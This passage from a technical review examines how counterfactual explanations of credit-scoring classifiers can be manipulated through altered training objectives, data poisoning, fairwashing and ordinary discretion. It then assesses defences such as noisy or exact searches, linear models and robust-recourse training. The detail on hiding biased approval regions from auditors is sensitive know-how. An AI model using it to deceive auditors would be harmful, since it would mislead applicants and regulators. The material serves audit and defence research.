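The amounts of poisoning are those that Artelt and colleagues needed for a significant increase in cost. On German Credit, 10% means 80 to 90 false applicants alongside about 800 real ones. The table gives only differences, not the original costs, so the reader can't tell whether an increase of 1.93 is a tenth of the original cost or a doubling. Across all three types of model, the cost rose in 33 of 36 combinations, and the three exceptions all involved FACE. Artelt and colleagues suggest that searches that require realistic counterfactuals may be more stable, since both FACE and the prototype-guided search took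 more poisoning to affect.

Targeting one group was harder. The gap between the groups' costs widened in 35 of 36 combinations, for example by 10.09 for DiCE and a neural network on Communities and Crime, but this took 40% poisoning for DiCE and FACE and 50% for the prototype-guided search. Artelt and colleagues think this is because the two groups overlap, so a false record meant for one also affects the other. They tested attacks on single people only with a neural network on the diabetes data, because each person required a complete new run. Costs rose there too.

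The attack lowers accuracy more as the number of false records grows, and accuracy falls most when the attacker targets everyone. The false records are hard to spot. Two standard methods for finding outliers were often fairly precise, meaning that many of the records they flagged were false, but they found a smaller share of the false records than random guessing did.

Artelt and colleagues consider an attacker who tampers with the training data more realistic than one who controls the training objective, partly because many large models learn from public data that nobody can check in detail. That reason applies less to credit, because a lender usually trains on its own customers' records. An outsider would have to take out real loans and default on them to corrupt those records, while an employee or a data supplier could alter them more easily. The lender could also alter them, and an inspector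 who read the training code would see nothing unusual.

Unlike the altered objective, successful poisoning may actually remove the nearby region of approval. An exact search would then confirm that approval requires a larger change, and the explanation would accurately describe a model that learned from false cases. Poisoning aimed at one group also tends to widen the disparity an auditor measures, whereas the altered objective shrinks it.

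### Freedom without an attack

Before anyone attacked counterfactual searches, researchers had manipulated other kinds of explanation. LIME and SHAP weight each feature by its influence on a decision, which they estimate by testing the model on altered copies of the person's data. Slack and colleagues built models that detect such copies and give innocuous decisions on them, while deciding real cases by race. In "fairwashing", the provider explains the model through a simple surrogate, which imitates most of its decisions but can leave out the objectionable features. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, found that experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust a classifier that used race and gender if they saw a misleading surrogate instead of the classifier's actual rules.

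Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that a provider with something to hide doesn't need any of these attacks. A bank that expects a refused applicant to use an explanation against it wants one the applicant can't contest, whereas an engineer debugging her own model wants the most informative one. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data that some methods rely on. Each option may be reasonable, so the bank can pick the one that suits it without optimising against any particular audit.

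On German Credit, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person with a standard black-box model. They also generated counterfactuals for a typical person with a gradient-boosted tree, a model that adds up many small decision trees. Fewer than half of these worked for a logistic regression, although the two models were almost equally accurate (76% and 74%). On a breast cancer data set, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a random forest with a similarly low error had none.

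Each of these explanations is correct for its own model, but the differences between them show that a bank can influence its explanations by choosing between equally accurate models. This gives the bank only crude control, because a different model changes everybody's explanations at once and some decisions too, but the choice is hard to challenge. Bordt and colleagues note that a code review could in principle uncover an explicit attack. An altered objective would be an example. It is much less clear how a reviewer could object to one accurate model in favour of another.

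They conclude that no explanation of a complicated model is the correct one, so an examiner has no standard to hold the provider to. This is more convincing for feature weights than for counterfactuals, because there is no agreed fact about how much a low income contributed to a refusal, but there is one about whether the model approves the applicant at £45,000. The distance to her nearest counterfactual is also a fact once someone has fixed the model and the distance measure. If a regulator prescribed that measure, including the data for scaling it, the bank's choice of search and settings would matter less, because an auditor could reject any needlessly distant counterfactual. The auditor would still need the computing power to find the closer one, and the bank would still choose the model.

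*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with two of the same authors, makes the argument more precise. It examines what a recipient learns from an explanation beyond the decision. An explanation counts as informative if the models that fit both the decision and the explanation form a less complex set than those that fit the decision alone. By this standard, a counterfactual is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but becomes informative if the model's score is known to change only at a limited rate.

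A rough calculation shows how such a limit would help the applicant who received the £45,000 letter. The letter describes a change of 1.875 on the MAD distance, so her nearest counterfactual is at most that far away. Suppose the bank also guarantees that the score never changes by more than 0.25 per unit of distance. Her score is 0.2 and must rise by at least 0.3 for approval, which takes a distance of at least 1.2. Her nearest counterfactual must then be between 1.2 and 1.875 away, so there can't be a pocket of approval at 0.58.

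Offering more than one counterfactual would help a little. Wachter and colleagues thought a diverse set would often be more informative than the single closest one. But if the bank also chooses the set, it can still leave out whatever it wants to hide.

The best reply to Bordt and colleagues is to let applicants choose some of the counterfactuals. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, accept much of the criticism. They ask whether a counterfactual gives people enough information to demand that a decision be revoked, and think it is an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. They propose letting refused applicants test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model.

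The applicant with the £45,000 letter could start by testing incomes between £30,000 and £45,000. If more income never hurts her chances, she could locate the lowest sufficient income to within £1,000 with four queries, each halving the range. She might also ask whether the bank would approve her next year, with the usual raise of £2,000 and a third year in her job. If the pocket at those values is open to women, this query would reveal it. The woman with the temporary job could ask about an income of €28,000 twice, once as a woman and once as a man. If the model approved only the man, she would have her evidence, whether or not any closer counterfactual existed.

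However, she would have to think of the right question, and with 99 features she is unlikely to guess it. Huang and Grote point out that when someone contests a decision, the person it affects has to detect the error. The bank also has a reason to allow few queries, because each answer reveals something about the model. Barocas and colleagues identified a tension between giving useful explanations and keeping a model hidden.

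Bordt and colleagues would probably say that this scheme depends mainly on the queries, and that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly. That is sound advice for an examiner with thousands of queries, but the letter is still useful to an applicant with five, because it gives her one approved point to start from.

The table compares these possibilities with the altered objective.

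| | What changes | Who can do it | Which claim becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered objective | The model's parameters, and the starting point of the search for favoured people | Whoever trains the model and knows the auditor's search | The explanation describes roughly the smallest sufficient change, and both groups face similar costs |
| Selection | The choice of which valid counterfactual to send | Whoever issues the explanation | The provider chose this explanation by its stated criterion |
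| Data poisoning | The training records | Anyone who can add records before training | The model learned its requirements from genuine cases |
| Ordinary discretion | Nothing beyond the usual choice of model, method, settings and reference data | Whoever makes those choices | This is the one true reason for the refusal |

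## Which changes to the counterfactual search make manipulation harder?

The altered objective works only while the auditor's search misses the nearby counterfactuals that the owner can reach with δ. The auditor can't change the model, but she can choose a different search. Slack and colleagues tested two changes to the search, using other starting points and using fewer features. Their third proposal, a smaller model, doesn't change the search. They didn't test a search guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual, though they suggested optimality guarantees for future work.

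### Starting the search somewhere else

In the main experiments, every search starts from the data it receives. Slack and colleagues tried three other starting points: the mean of the cases the model approves, a point with each feature set randomly between its lowest and highest values, and the person's data plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every feature. The table compares the results for these starting points on Communities and Crime with the main results.

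| Search | Start | Protected | Non-protected | Non-protected with δ | Cost reduction | Accuracy | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | Person's data | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1× | 80.9% | 0.80 |
| Wachter | Mean of approved cases | 42.4 | 42.3 | 2.50 | 16.9× | 81.4% | 0.65 |
| Wachter | Random point | 16.2 | 15.7 | 3.79 | 4.3× | 80.2% | 0.65 |
| Wachter | Person's data plus noise | 11.7 | 10.3 | 8.59 | 1.2× | 75.3% | 0.36 |
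| DiCE | Person's data | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5× | 81.1% | 1.73 |
| DiCE | Random point | 48.3 | 42.3 | 12.3 | 3.4× | 78.9% | 1.24 |

Going by the cost reduction, noise nearly stops the attack on the Wachter search, a random start weakens it, and starting from the mean hardly matters. (The 4.3× is probably a slip, because the non-protected costs in that row give 4.1×.)

Slack and colleagues must have trained a separate model for each of these starts, although the paper's wording suggests that a single manipulated model faced all of them. A model's accuracy doesn't depend on where someone later starts a counterfactual search, yet the Wachter rows have four different accuracies and three sizes of δ. Presumably each new start was built into the training. If so, the defence was tested against an owner who knew about the start in advance, which is a harder test than one against an owner who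 didn't.

Separate training also means that only an owner who tries to manipulate a noisy search loses the 5.6 points of accuracy, about 22 of the 400 test communities. In the caption, Slack and colleagues call noise effective "at the cost to accuracy", but the search runs after training, so an honest lender can add noise to it without changing the model.

The weak result for the mean start is surprising because the searches for x and x + δ then begin at the same point. This is probably because λ starts at 1, where the distance term dominates and pulls the candidate back to the input. If the input is x + δ and the model approves it, the search ends there. If the input is x, the model rejects it, λ doubles, and a later run stops at a distant approved point. In the one-feature example, a search that starts at −4 still returns −3 for the man, and 0.5 once the owner has added δ.

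Noise with a standard deviation of 1 moves a feature by about 0.8 on average, so over 99 features it moves the start by a total of about 79. The δ on that model totals only 0.36, so the start is almost the same whether or not the owner adds δ first. The search then has to get from that start back to a point near the person. The Wachter search mostly did, judging by its average costs of 11.7 and 10.3. The prototype-guided search did worse, with average costs of 64.63 and 72.08 with noise, compared with about 22 when it started from the person's own data. Some of that increase may come from the retrained model, but an applicant could be told to make changes three times as large.

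Swamping δ can't fully explain the 1.2×, though, because a random start doesn't depend on δ and still left a reduction of about 4×. The model trained against noise is also the least accurate of the group and has the smallest δ, so perhaps its training went badly. Slack and colleagues give one figure per start and don't mention repeated runs. An owner willing to train for longer could average each training step over many noisy starts, but nobody seems to have tested whether that restores the effect.

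A more basic problem is that the 1.2× ratio applies only if the owner also uses the noisy search for the favoured group, which nothing forces the owner to do. The first stage of training gives x + δ a high score whatever search comes later, so an ordinary search started from x + δ might still return a counterfactual close to x. Slack and colleagues don't report how far from x that search's counterfactuals are on this model. Noise helps the auditor only if it leads her own search to the nearby counterfactuals, and a low ratio doesn't show that it does.

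### Misplaced figures

An appendix reports the same tests for the other two searches. For the sparse variant, the 7.43× cost reduction reported for a random start is almost certainly an error. It is far larger than the 2.3× from the person's own data, and two table entries look swapped. The table gives 1.83 as the disparity and 0.23 as the non-protected cost with δ, but the costs for the two groups are 1.94 and 1.71, which differ by 0.23. The 7.43 comes from dividing 1.71 by 0.23. The corrected ratio is 1.71/1.83, or about 0.93×, so δ slightly raised the cost of recourse. The DiCE column for German Credit seems to have the same two entries swapped, although its ratio is right.

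With that correction, the three new starting points leave ratios between 0.74× and 1.15× for the sparse and prototype-guided searches on Communities and Crime, so the manipulation largely fails with any of them. Slack and colleagues describe noise as consistently the most effective, but these figures don't support that. The lowest ratio comes from the random starting point for the sparse search and from the mean for the prototype-guided search.

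On German Credit, the stated ratio for the Wachter search with noise is 1.38×, the highest of the three. Several other ratios in that table don't match the costs above them. The models are also less accurate (65.8% to 68.5%) than approving every applicant, which would be right about 70% of the time, so a lender would have no reason to use them.

### Letting the search change fewer features

For the other defence, Slack and colleagues started with all 99 features of Communities and Crime, barred the search from changing 10 chosen at random, and trained a new manipulated model. They repeated this until the search could change only 59 features, and averaged five runs for each number of features. The cost reduction shrank as the search had fewer features to change, with little effect on accuracy. They recommend searching over as few features as possible where safety matters.

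Here the paper reports that the model was retrained each time. Restricting the search to a small number of features isn't enough on its own to prevent manipulation. The German Credit search changes only 7 features, and adding the perturbation δ still halves the cost of the counterfactuals found by sparse Wachter and DiCE.

Removing features from the search affects the applicant differently depending on which features are removed. She loses nothing if the search can no longer change her age, which she can't change anyway. But removing features at random also rules out changes she could make. Cutting the search from 99 features to 59 reduces the number of feature pairs it can change from 4,851 to 1,711. With fewer features, the nearest counterfactual can't get any closer and will often be further away.

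If the bank's search can change income but not years in the job, it can't reach the pocket at £32,000 and 3 years, so the applicant's letter says £45,000. The model would still approve someone in the pocket, and the bank could still tell a favoured applicant about it. An auditor who uses the same restricted search won't find the pocket either. A lower cost reduction in this test may therefore mean only that the search can no longer reach a pocket that is still in the model.

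### Exact search

An exact search doesn't depend on a starting point. For a network of ReLU units, the solver works from a list of linear conditions. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, which is already linear. The difficulty is the unit itself, which turns its input a into y = max(0, a). A variable z that can only be 0 or 1 takes care of that:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ a + M(1 − z), y ≤ Mz

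M is a number that always exceeds the absolute value of a. The constraints force y to equal a when z is 1 and 0 when z is 0. Another constraint requires the model to approve the candidate. The solver then minimises the distance, which can also be written in linear form if it is a sum of absolute differences.

Ten units already have 1,024 combinations of z, so the solver can't try them all on a large network. Instead it fixes a few of the z's, which defines a branch of the search, and lets the others take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is easy to solve, and no real solution in the branch can be closer than its minimum distance. Suppose the solver has already found an approved point at a distance of 0.6. If the relaxed minimum for some branch is 0.9, the solver can discard the whole branch. Once it has searched or discarded every branch, the best point it has found is provably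 the nearest counterfactual, because none of the discarded branches can contain a closer one.

This defeats the one-feature example, where an exact search from the man's own data returns 0.4. It also defeats the manipulation in general, and the argument is short. A(x + δ) is an approved point. An exact search returns the approved point closest to x. Therefore

d(x, A(x)) ≤ d(x, A(x + δ))

and the cost reduction can't exceed 1 for any model or any δ, as long as both searches use the same distance and the same features. A solver that stops early can still be useful. If it proves that its answer is at most 5% further away than the nearest counterfactual, the cost reduction can't exceed 1.05.

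How practical it is to find the nearest counterfactual depends on the model. For a linear model, the calculation is simple. A decision tree is almost as easy, because each approved leaf is a box with straight sides. A program can find the closest point in each box and keep the nearest one, so a tree with 500 leaves needs at most 500 such calculations. Neural networks and models that combine many trees need a solver.

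Ahmed and colleagues tested a solver-based method called Proplace on credit data with 20 features, using a network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLU units. Proplace found a counterfactual for every case in a sample of at most 50 refused cases, taking 91 seconds in total. On a linear model it took 8 seconds. The Wachter search took 38 seconds on the same network but found a counterfactual for only 70% of the cases. Proplace also requires its counterfactuals to withstand small changes to the model, so its time isn't a direct measure of how long it takes to find the nearest counterfactual. But it suggests that solvers can handle credit models of this size.

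The manipulated networks of 2021 had 800 hidden units and up to 99 features. On the deeper networks in *DASH*, an exact solver finished only 38% of the problems within its time limit. If Slack and colleagues used tanh units, as they write in the proceedings, the encoding above doesn't apply exactly, and a solver would have to approximate each curve with straight pieces. In their survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) also note that exact solving may be viable only for certain types of model. The defence is certain to work in theory, but nobody seems to have published an exact search on a manipulated network.

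If the solver stops before finishing, the auditor has only a range for each group's average. Suppose the solver has shown that the average change refused women need for approval is between 1.1 and 2.4, and that for refused men it is between 0.4 and 2.4. The true averages could be equal, women's could be up to 2 higher, or men's could be up to 1.3 higher, so the auditor can't tell which group, if either, needs the larger change. An unfinished run can still show that an individual letter didn't describe the smallest change, because finding one closer approved point is enough.

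Exact search can't correct a bad distance measure. In the earlier example, the applicant had one counterfactual at £45,000 and 2 years in the job and another at £38,000 and 5 years. With a MAD of £8,000 for income, their distances were 1.875 and 2. If the bank instead calculated the MAD from customers with more similar incomes and got £6,000, the distances would be 2.5 and 2.33, making the second counterfactual nearer. A solver would give a correct proof in both cases, so an owner who chooses the scaling data can influence which counterfactual is proved nearest.

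### Many starts

When an exact solver is too slow, the auditor can run a hill-climbing search from many starting points and keep the closest result, as Wachter and colleagues did in 2017. This works on any model that the basic search can handle, and the searches can run in parallel. Any closer counterfactual it finds is real, but one may exist even if the search finds none.

How much multiple starts help depends on how likely each one is to lead into the pocket. If the chance is 5%, all of 50 independent starts miss the pocket about 8% of the time, and all of 100 miss it 0.6% of the time. But the chance shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. If a start had to fall in the correct half of the range for each of 20 features, about one in a million would succeed.

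Random starting points close to the person can match the size of δ, which the owner wants to keep small, but usually not its direction. With noise of 0.01 standard deviations per feature, the total shift over 99 features is about 0.79, almost exactly the size of δ in the main Wachter experiment. But a random shift across 99 features typically has only about 8% of its length along any given direction, so hundreds of small random shifts could all miss the counterfactual that the owner's one learned shift leads to.

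The DiCE row with random initialisation, which uses the nearest of four counterfactuals, comes closest to testing many starts. The cost reduction fell from 4.5× to 3.4×, but four starts are little evidence of what a hundred independent runs would find.

### Similar people and later models

Researchers call a counterfactual method "robust" for several reasons, most of which have little to do with this manipulation. The relevant one is stability under small input changes, which means people with almost the same data should get similar explanations. Validity after retraining is a different property. It means the applicant who reaches £45,000 should still get her loan if the bank has since updated its model.

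Jiang and colleagues list 35 papers in their survey. Eighteen deal with changes to the model, nine with applicants who follow the advice inexactly, three with choosing among equally good models, and only five with changes to the input. One of those five is the 2021 manipulation paper.

Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, proposed a measure of input stability that they call local instability:

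E[d(A(x), A(x′))]

Here x′ is a slightly changed copy of the person's data, and E averages over many such copies. A low value means the counterfactual hardly moves when the data change slightly.

Even an exact search can score badly on this measure. In the one-feature example, the nearest counterfactual is −3 for a person at −1.31 and 0.4 for a person at −1.29, so two people 0.02 apart get explanations 3.4 apart. Artelt and colleagues prove that two people's nearest counterfactuals can differ by at most twice the distance between the people plus twice the distance from the first person to their counterfactual, which is 3.42 here.

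The costs, however, are both 1.69. With exact search, two people's costs can never differ by more than the distance between them, because each can reach the other's counterfactual by first moving to the other's position. On the model manipulated for the Wachter search, a δ with a total size of 0.80 reduced the average cost from 35.31 to 1.76. An auditor looking for this kind of manipulation should therefore check whether small input changes cause big jumps in cost, rather than rely on the counterfactual's location alone.

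The same is true of linear models. Artelt and colleagues prove that if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each of d features and distance is squared Euclidean, the local instability of a linear model is exactly d − 1. That is 98 for 99 features and 58 for 59, although a linear model has no pockets to hide. The instability arises only because the counterfactual moves along the boundary with the person.

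Artelt and colleagues recommend plausible counterfactuals, which must lie where real data are reasonably common. They compared how far plausible and nearest counterfactuals moved under random noise, using three data sets and three simple types of model, and the plausible ones moved less in all nine combinations. For softmax regression, the median movement fell from 10.16 to 1.87 on wine data but only from 24.04 to 22.48 on breast cancer data. They did not test an attacker or neural networks. Requiring plausibility can also make recourse longer, and it may not exclude the pockets that the owner created in the model, since the counterfactuals found with δ in 2021 looked more realistic than the others. The prototype-guided search also aims for realistic results, and the manipulation still achieved 2.6× against it.

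The newest of the five input-stability papers in the survey is by Leofante and Potyka (2024). According to Jiang and colleagues, it shows that if each person gets only one counterfactual, it can be impossible to guarantee that similar people get similar ones, as with the two people above. Leofante and Potyka's method therefore returns a set of counterfactuals for each person, and they prove that, under some assumptions, similar people's sets contain similar counterfactuals. For example, the people at −1.31 and −1.29 could both get −3 and 0.4.

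Ahmed and colleagues tested this method in 2026 with a neural network on German Credit. All its counterfactuals were valid, and their average distance from the person was 0.227, compared with 1.104 for DiCE. The run took about 1 second, while DiCE took more than 7 minutes. However, the options were much closer to each other, so applicants had less choice. The method uses approved training cases to search for counterfactuals, which should make it hard for a small δ to change the results much. It may also miss a pocket that contains no training cases. Ahmed and colleagues didn't measure input stability. They tested robustness to later models instead, by generating counterfactuals for a network trained on one version of the credit data and checking them on a network trained on another. Between 34% and 100% were valid on both, depending on the method.

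Much of the recent work on robust recourse concerns later models too. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for the nearest point that all models in a certain set would approve. The set approximates all the models whose training loss is at most ε worse than the best one's. For a linear model with parameters θ, a candidate x_c has to satisfy

θ·x_c − √(2ε · x_cᵀH⁻¹x_c) ≥ t

where t is the score needed for approval and H measures how sharply the training loss rises as the parameters change. The square root is a safety margin, which gets bigger where equally good models disagree more.

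Turbal and colleagues also claim that their method is stable under input changes. For linear models, the formula does imply this, because the points that satisfy it form a region without dents or separate pockets. When a person's input changes, the nearest point in such a region moves no further than the input does. But a linear model's region of approved inputs has no dents or pockets even without this method. For a neural network, the method allows only the last layer to vary and treats the other layers as fixed. The region of approved inputs can then have any shape, so this argument for stability does not apply.

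Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*, instead limit how far the model's parameters can move. They minimise the "price" of recourse, which combines its cost with a penalty for falling short of approval under the worst model within that limit. On German Credit with logistic regression, the price was 0.85 in one setting, compared with 1.03 for an earlier gradient-based method. Their proof of optimality covers only generalised linear models such as logistic regression, and it assumes that the worst model differs from the original in just one parameter. That assumption holds if the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, as in this comparison. It fails for the ordinary Euclidean limit, where spreading the change over two equally important parameters does about 41% more damage.

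For a neural network, Kyaw and colleagues first replace the model with a linear approximation around the person. At 0 in the one-feature example, that approximation slopes to the left, away from the pocket the owner has hidden, so the method would miss it. A method that allowed for retraining without such an approximation might find the pocket and reject it, since a narrow pocket could easily disappear in the next version of the model. Rejecting it may be right for an applicant who needs years to act on the advice. But an auditor who compared groups this way could find that they need equally large changes, even though a smaller change would still be enough for one of them under the current model.

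## Can a different model or training objective make explanations more reliable?

Slack and colleagues also tested whether a smaller network is harder to manipulate by training manipulated models of different sizes against the Wachter search on Communities and Crime. Adding parameters raised the cost reduction by a factor of about 1.5, while a network with a quarter of the parameters gave a much smaller reduction.

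The plot's caption says the opposite, that smaller models are "more effective at hiding their biases". This is almost certainly a slip, because the introduction, main text and recommendations all describe a smaller model as a defence.

The smaller network's accuracy fell from 80% to 72%, so it misclassified about 32 more of the 400 test communities. But this network was manipulated, and Slack and colleagues don't report the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network of the same size. A small network may predict well when it doesn't also have to meet the owner's other aims. If so, the defence would lower an honest lender's accuracy by much less than 8 points.

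The smaller network is still fairly large. If it is a reduced version of the network from the main experiments, it has about 35,000 parameters, or 22 for every community in the training data. A logistic regression on the same 99 features has 100 parameters.

### Why a linear model has no hidden pockets

Because a linear model approves everyone on one side of a flat boundary, there is nowhere to put a separate pocket.

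Suppose the bank uses a scorecard with 1 point for every £1,000 of income and 2 points for every year in the job, and the applicant is 12 points short. With the MADs from the first example, moving a distance of 1 adds 8 points if the change is in income and 6 points if it is in years in the job. Her nearest counterfactual is therefore a raise of £12,000, at a distance of 1.5. The auditor can calculate this by division, without a search.

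A perturbation of £2,000 and one year adds 4 points to everyone's score, men and women alike, and leaves this applicant 8 points short. δ would have to add 12 points to get her approved by itself, which requires a size of at least 1.5. A hill-climbing search may still overshoot the boundary, but no small perturbation can reveal a much shorter route to approval. Slack and colleagues tested no linear model, but the argument doesn't depend on an experiment. A linear model can still discriminate, for example by giving women fewer points, but anyone with access to the weights can see that.

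The restriction reduces accuracy somewhat when features matter in combination. A scorecard can't rate the same debt as harmless at a high income and dangerous at a low one unless someone adds that combination as a feature. On German Credit the loss may be small, since the logistic regression that Bordt and colleagues trained was only 2 points less accurate than their boosted trees. A less flexible model also gives an honest owner fewer ways to improve people's recourse.

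### Training for equal recourse

Gupta and Nokhiz tested their penalty for unequal recourse with a support vector machine, a classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from both classes. Moving the boundary changes who is refused, so they retrained repeatedly, each time using the previous model's refusals. The table shows how much they reduced the gap between the groups' average distances from the boundary.

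| Data set | Linear, training data | Linear, test data | Polynomial, training data | Polynomial, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 80% | 0% | 91% | 23% |
| Credit card default | 52% | 29% | 51% | 50% |
| ProPublica recidivism | 84% | 16% | 99% | 23% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 90% | 9% | 100% | 55% |

Accuracy fell by no more than 1%. The polynomial version, whose boundary can curve, did better on every test set, which Gupta and Nokhiz attribute to its extra parameters. The results are not fully comparable, because they measure the polynomial version's distances in a transformed space where the boundary is flat. Equal distances in that space need not mean equal changes in income or years.

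The test results matter most to future applicants, and they are much weaker than the training results. On German Credit, the linear version closed four fifths of the gap for people in the training data but, on average, none of it for new people.

Using the penalty repeatedly can also make advice unstable. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) simulates this method. In one run, refused people initially had to raise one feature to be approved, but 15 time steps later they had to lower both. Someone who had followed the early advice would have moved in the wrong direction.

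### Training so that recourse exists

Equal recourse is little help if both groups are far from approval. Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, therefore trained models to approve people after changes they could realistically make:

min_θ E[ ℓ(f(x), y) + β · min_{v∈Δ} ℓ(f(x + v), 1) ]

Here ℓ is the classification loss, β is a weight, and Δ is a declared set of permitted changes v. The second term is small if at least one permitted change leads to approval. In the experiments, Δ covered one or two features per data set and let each change by up to 0.75 standard deviations.

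This resembles the approval term in the manipulative objective, which also rewards the model for approving an altered version of a refused person. But Ross and colleagues include everybody, let v differ from person to person, and state which changes they allow, whereas the manipulation uses one secret δ for one group.

With Ross and colleagues' method, the share of refused people for whom a gradient search found recourse rose from 21% to 50% on the Adult census data, while accuracy fell from 83.0% to 78.7%. On recidivism data the share rose from 58% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 66.7% to 56.5%. They write that the method doesn't sacrifice performance, which is hard to reconcile with a 10-point loss. Judging by their figures, the share of unfavourable decisions on the recidivism data also fell from about 28% to 2% or 3%, so much of the improvement there came from giving almost everyone the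 favourable decision.

Developers can also set the approval threshold so that, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of applicants are either approved or have recourse. This guarantee holds only if later applicants resemble the earlier ones. A model that approved everyone would also satisfy it.

### Counterfactual Training

*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) puts the counterfactual search inside the training loop, as the manipulation does, but the goal is to make counterfactuals look like real members of the desired class and respect limits on what people can change.

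In each round, the program draws a sample of people, up to 5,000 on the larger data sets. It picks a target class for each of them and a real case x⁺ from that class. It then runs a gradient search of up to 30 steps from the person's data and keeps two points from the path. One is the finished counterfactual, x_cf. The other is x_near, the last point at which no feature has changed by more than a small limit. With the default weights, the training objective for one person is roughly

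L + 0.5 · [s(x_cf) − s(x⁺)] + 0.25 · ℓ(x_near, y) + λ_reg · [s(x_cf)² + s(x⁺)²]

where L is the ordinary classification loss and s is the raw score for the target class, before the model converts it to a probability.

The term weighted 0.5 is the contrastive term. Suppose a real approved applicant has a raw score of 3, and the search finds a counterfactual with a score of 5 in a region with hardly any approved applicants. The bracket is then 5 − 3 = 2, and training lowers the counterfactual's score and raises the real applicant's. Once the counterfactuals resemble real cases, training raises and lowers scores in the same region, and the two effects cancel out.

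The adversarial term, weighted 0.25, trains the model to keep its decision the same when a person's data changes very slightly. The last term keeps the raw scores from growing without limit, since the model could otherwise easily shrink the contrastive term that way.

If a feature such as age isn't allowed to change, the search for counterfactuals can't alter it, and the program also replaces the age of x⁺ with that of x_cf in the contrastive term. In a linear model, the derivative of that term with respect to a feature's weight is the feature's value in x_cf minus its value in x⁺. If approved applicants earn one unit more than the counterfactuals, the derivative for income is −1, so training increases the weight on income. For age the difference is zero, so the term doesn't change the weight on age, and the model comes to depend relatively more on income. Altmeyer and colleagues prove this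 for linear classifiers under strong assumptions about the data, including that features are independent within each class.

### What the experiments found

They compared small networks trained this way with conventionally trained ones on nine data sets: four artificial, four of real tabular data, and one of handwritten digit images. They generated the counterfactuals mainly with ECCCo, a search method that favours points typical of what the model has learned about the target class. Implausibility in the table is the average distance from a counterfactual to real cases in that class.

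| Data set | Implausibility | Cost, all features free | Cost, age fixed | Valid, ordinary training | Valid, Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −0.2% | +4.6% | −4.0% | 99% | 68% |
| California housing | −10.7% | +33.0% | −44.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | −10.1% | −27.4% | +18.2% | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −10.7% | +22.4% | −66.0% | 100% | 94% |

The validity columns cover searches in which all features were free to change, and none of the changes on Adult is statistically significant. The "up to 90%" improvement in plausibility that Altmeyer and colleagues report comes from an artificial data set of concentric circles and uses a different measure, which compares whole distributions. By that measure, plausibility improved by 25% to 63% on the real tabular data sets.

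Counterfactual Training had mixed effects on cost. With certain features fixed, cost fell by about 18% on average over the nine data sets, but with all features free to change, it rose slightly. Altmeyer and colleagues write in an appendix that it fell on most data sets, but their own table shows a fall on only four of the nine. The averages also leave out cases where the search found no valid counterfactual. On the credit card data, these made up 28% of cases after Counterfactual Training, and they may well have been the hardest. Altmeyer and colleagues say a longer search would find more valid counterfactuals.

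Reduced reliance on age doesn't explain the recourse costs on the two credit data sets either. On the credit card data, the cost of recourse with age fixed rose even though the network's measured sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero. On Give Me Some Credit, that cost fell sharply even though the sensitivity rose from 0.16 to 0.71.

The clearest success was in adversarial robustness. Altmeyer and colleagues tested this with two standard attacks that changed each feature in the test data by up to 0.1. Some ordinarily trained networks dropped to nearly zero accuracy, while the others lost far less. Accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same except on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where it fell substantially.

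Training networks with only the contrastive or only the adversarial term also improved robustness, though the full objective improved it most. The contrastive term accounted for most of the gain in plausibility. Adding the adversarial term helped on Adult, where many categorical features limit the search to few valid counterfactuals. On the two credit data sets, the full objective was no better for plausibility than the individual terms.

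The manipulation needs the model to reverse its decision after a small shift, so this kind of robustness works against it. In the strongest manipulated model of 2021, δ averaged less than 0.01 standard deviations per feature. Such a δ would be unlikely to work on a network that really kept its decisions under any change of 0.1 per feature, if both used the same scale. That robustness would not rule out the δ of 2.50 over seven features on German Credit.

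The contrastive term offers less protection. It penalises unrealistic approvals only where a search ends during training. In the one-feature example, the search from 0 never visits the pocket at 0.4, so the term would leave the pocket in place unless another person's search ended there.

### What separates these objectives from the manipulative one?

All of these objectives shape the decision boundary around explanations, and some of their terms are almost identical. Checking whether explanations are minimal with an exact search might distinguish manipulative objectives from those meant to make explanations more reliable. The strongest manipulated model fails this test. Adding δ cuts the average cost for its non-protected group by 33.55, so the explanations an auditor sees for that group exceed the minimum cost by at least that much on average.

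But methods that aren't meant to manipulate explanations can fail too. Ross and colleagues' fast procedure for computing recourse follows a linear approximation of the score, so it usually moves each permitted feature as far as the limit allows. Altmeyer and colleagues deliberately accept counterfactuals that are farther from the original input in order to make them more plausible.

Comparing how far each group's letters exceed the minimum change is more informative. In the earlier example, the woman's letter describes a change of 1.875. If the pocket at £32,000 and 3 years is open to her, her nearest counterfactual is at most 0.58 away, so her letter exceeds the minimum by about 1.3, while the man's exceeds it by little or nothing. A policy of sending plausible counterfactuals should make both letters describe larger changes. The increase might be greater for women if the data contain few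 approved women, so a difference between the groups needs explaining but doesn't prove manipulation. If the pocket is open only to men, the woman's letter may already describe the minimum change, and the bias appears as a difference in how far each group is from its nearest counterfactuals.

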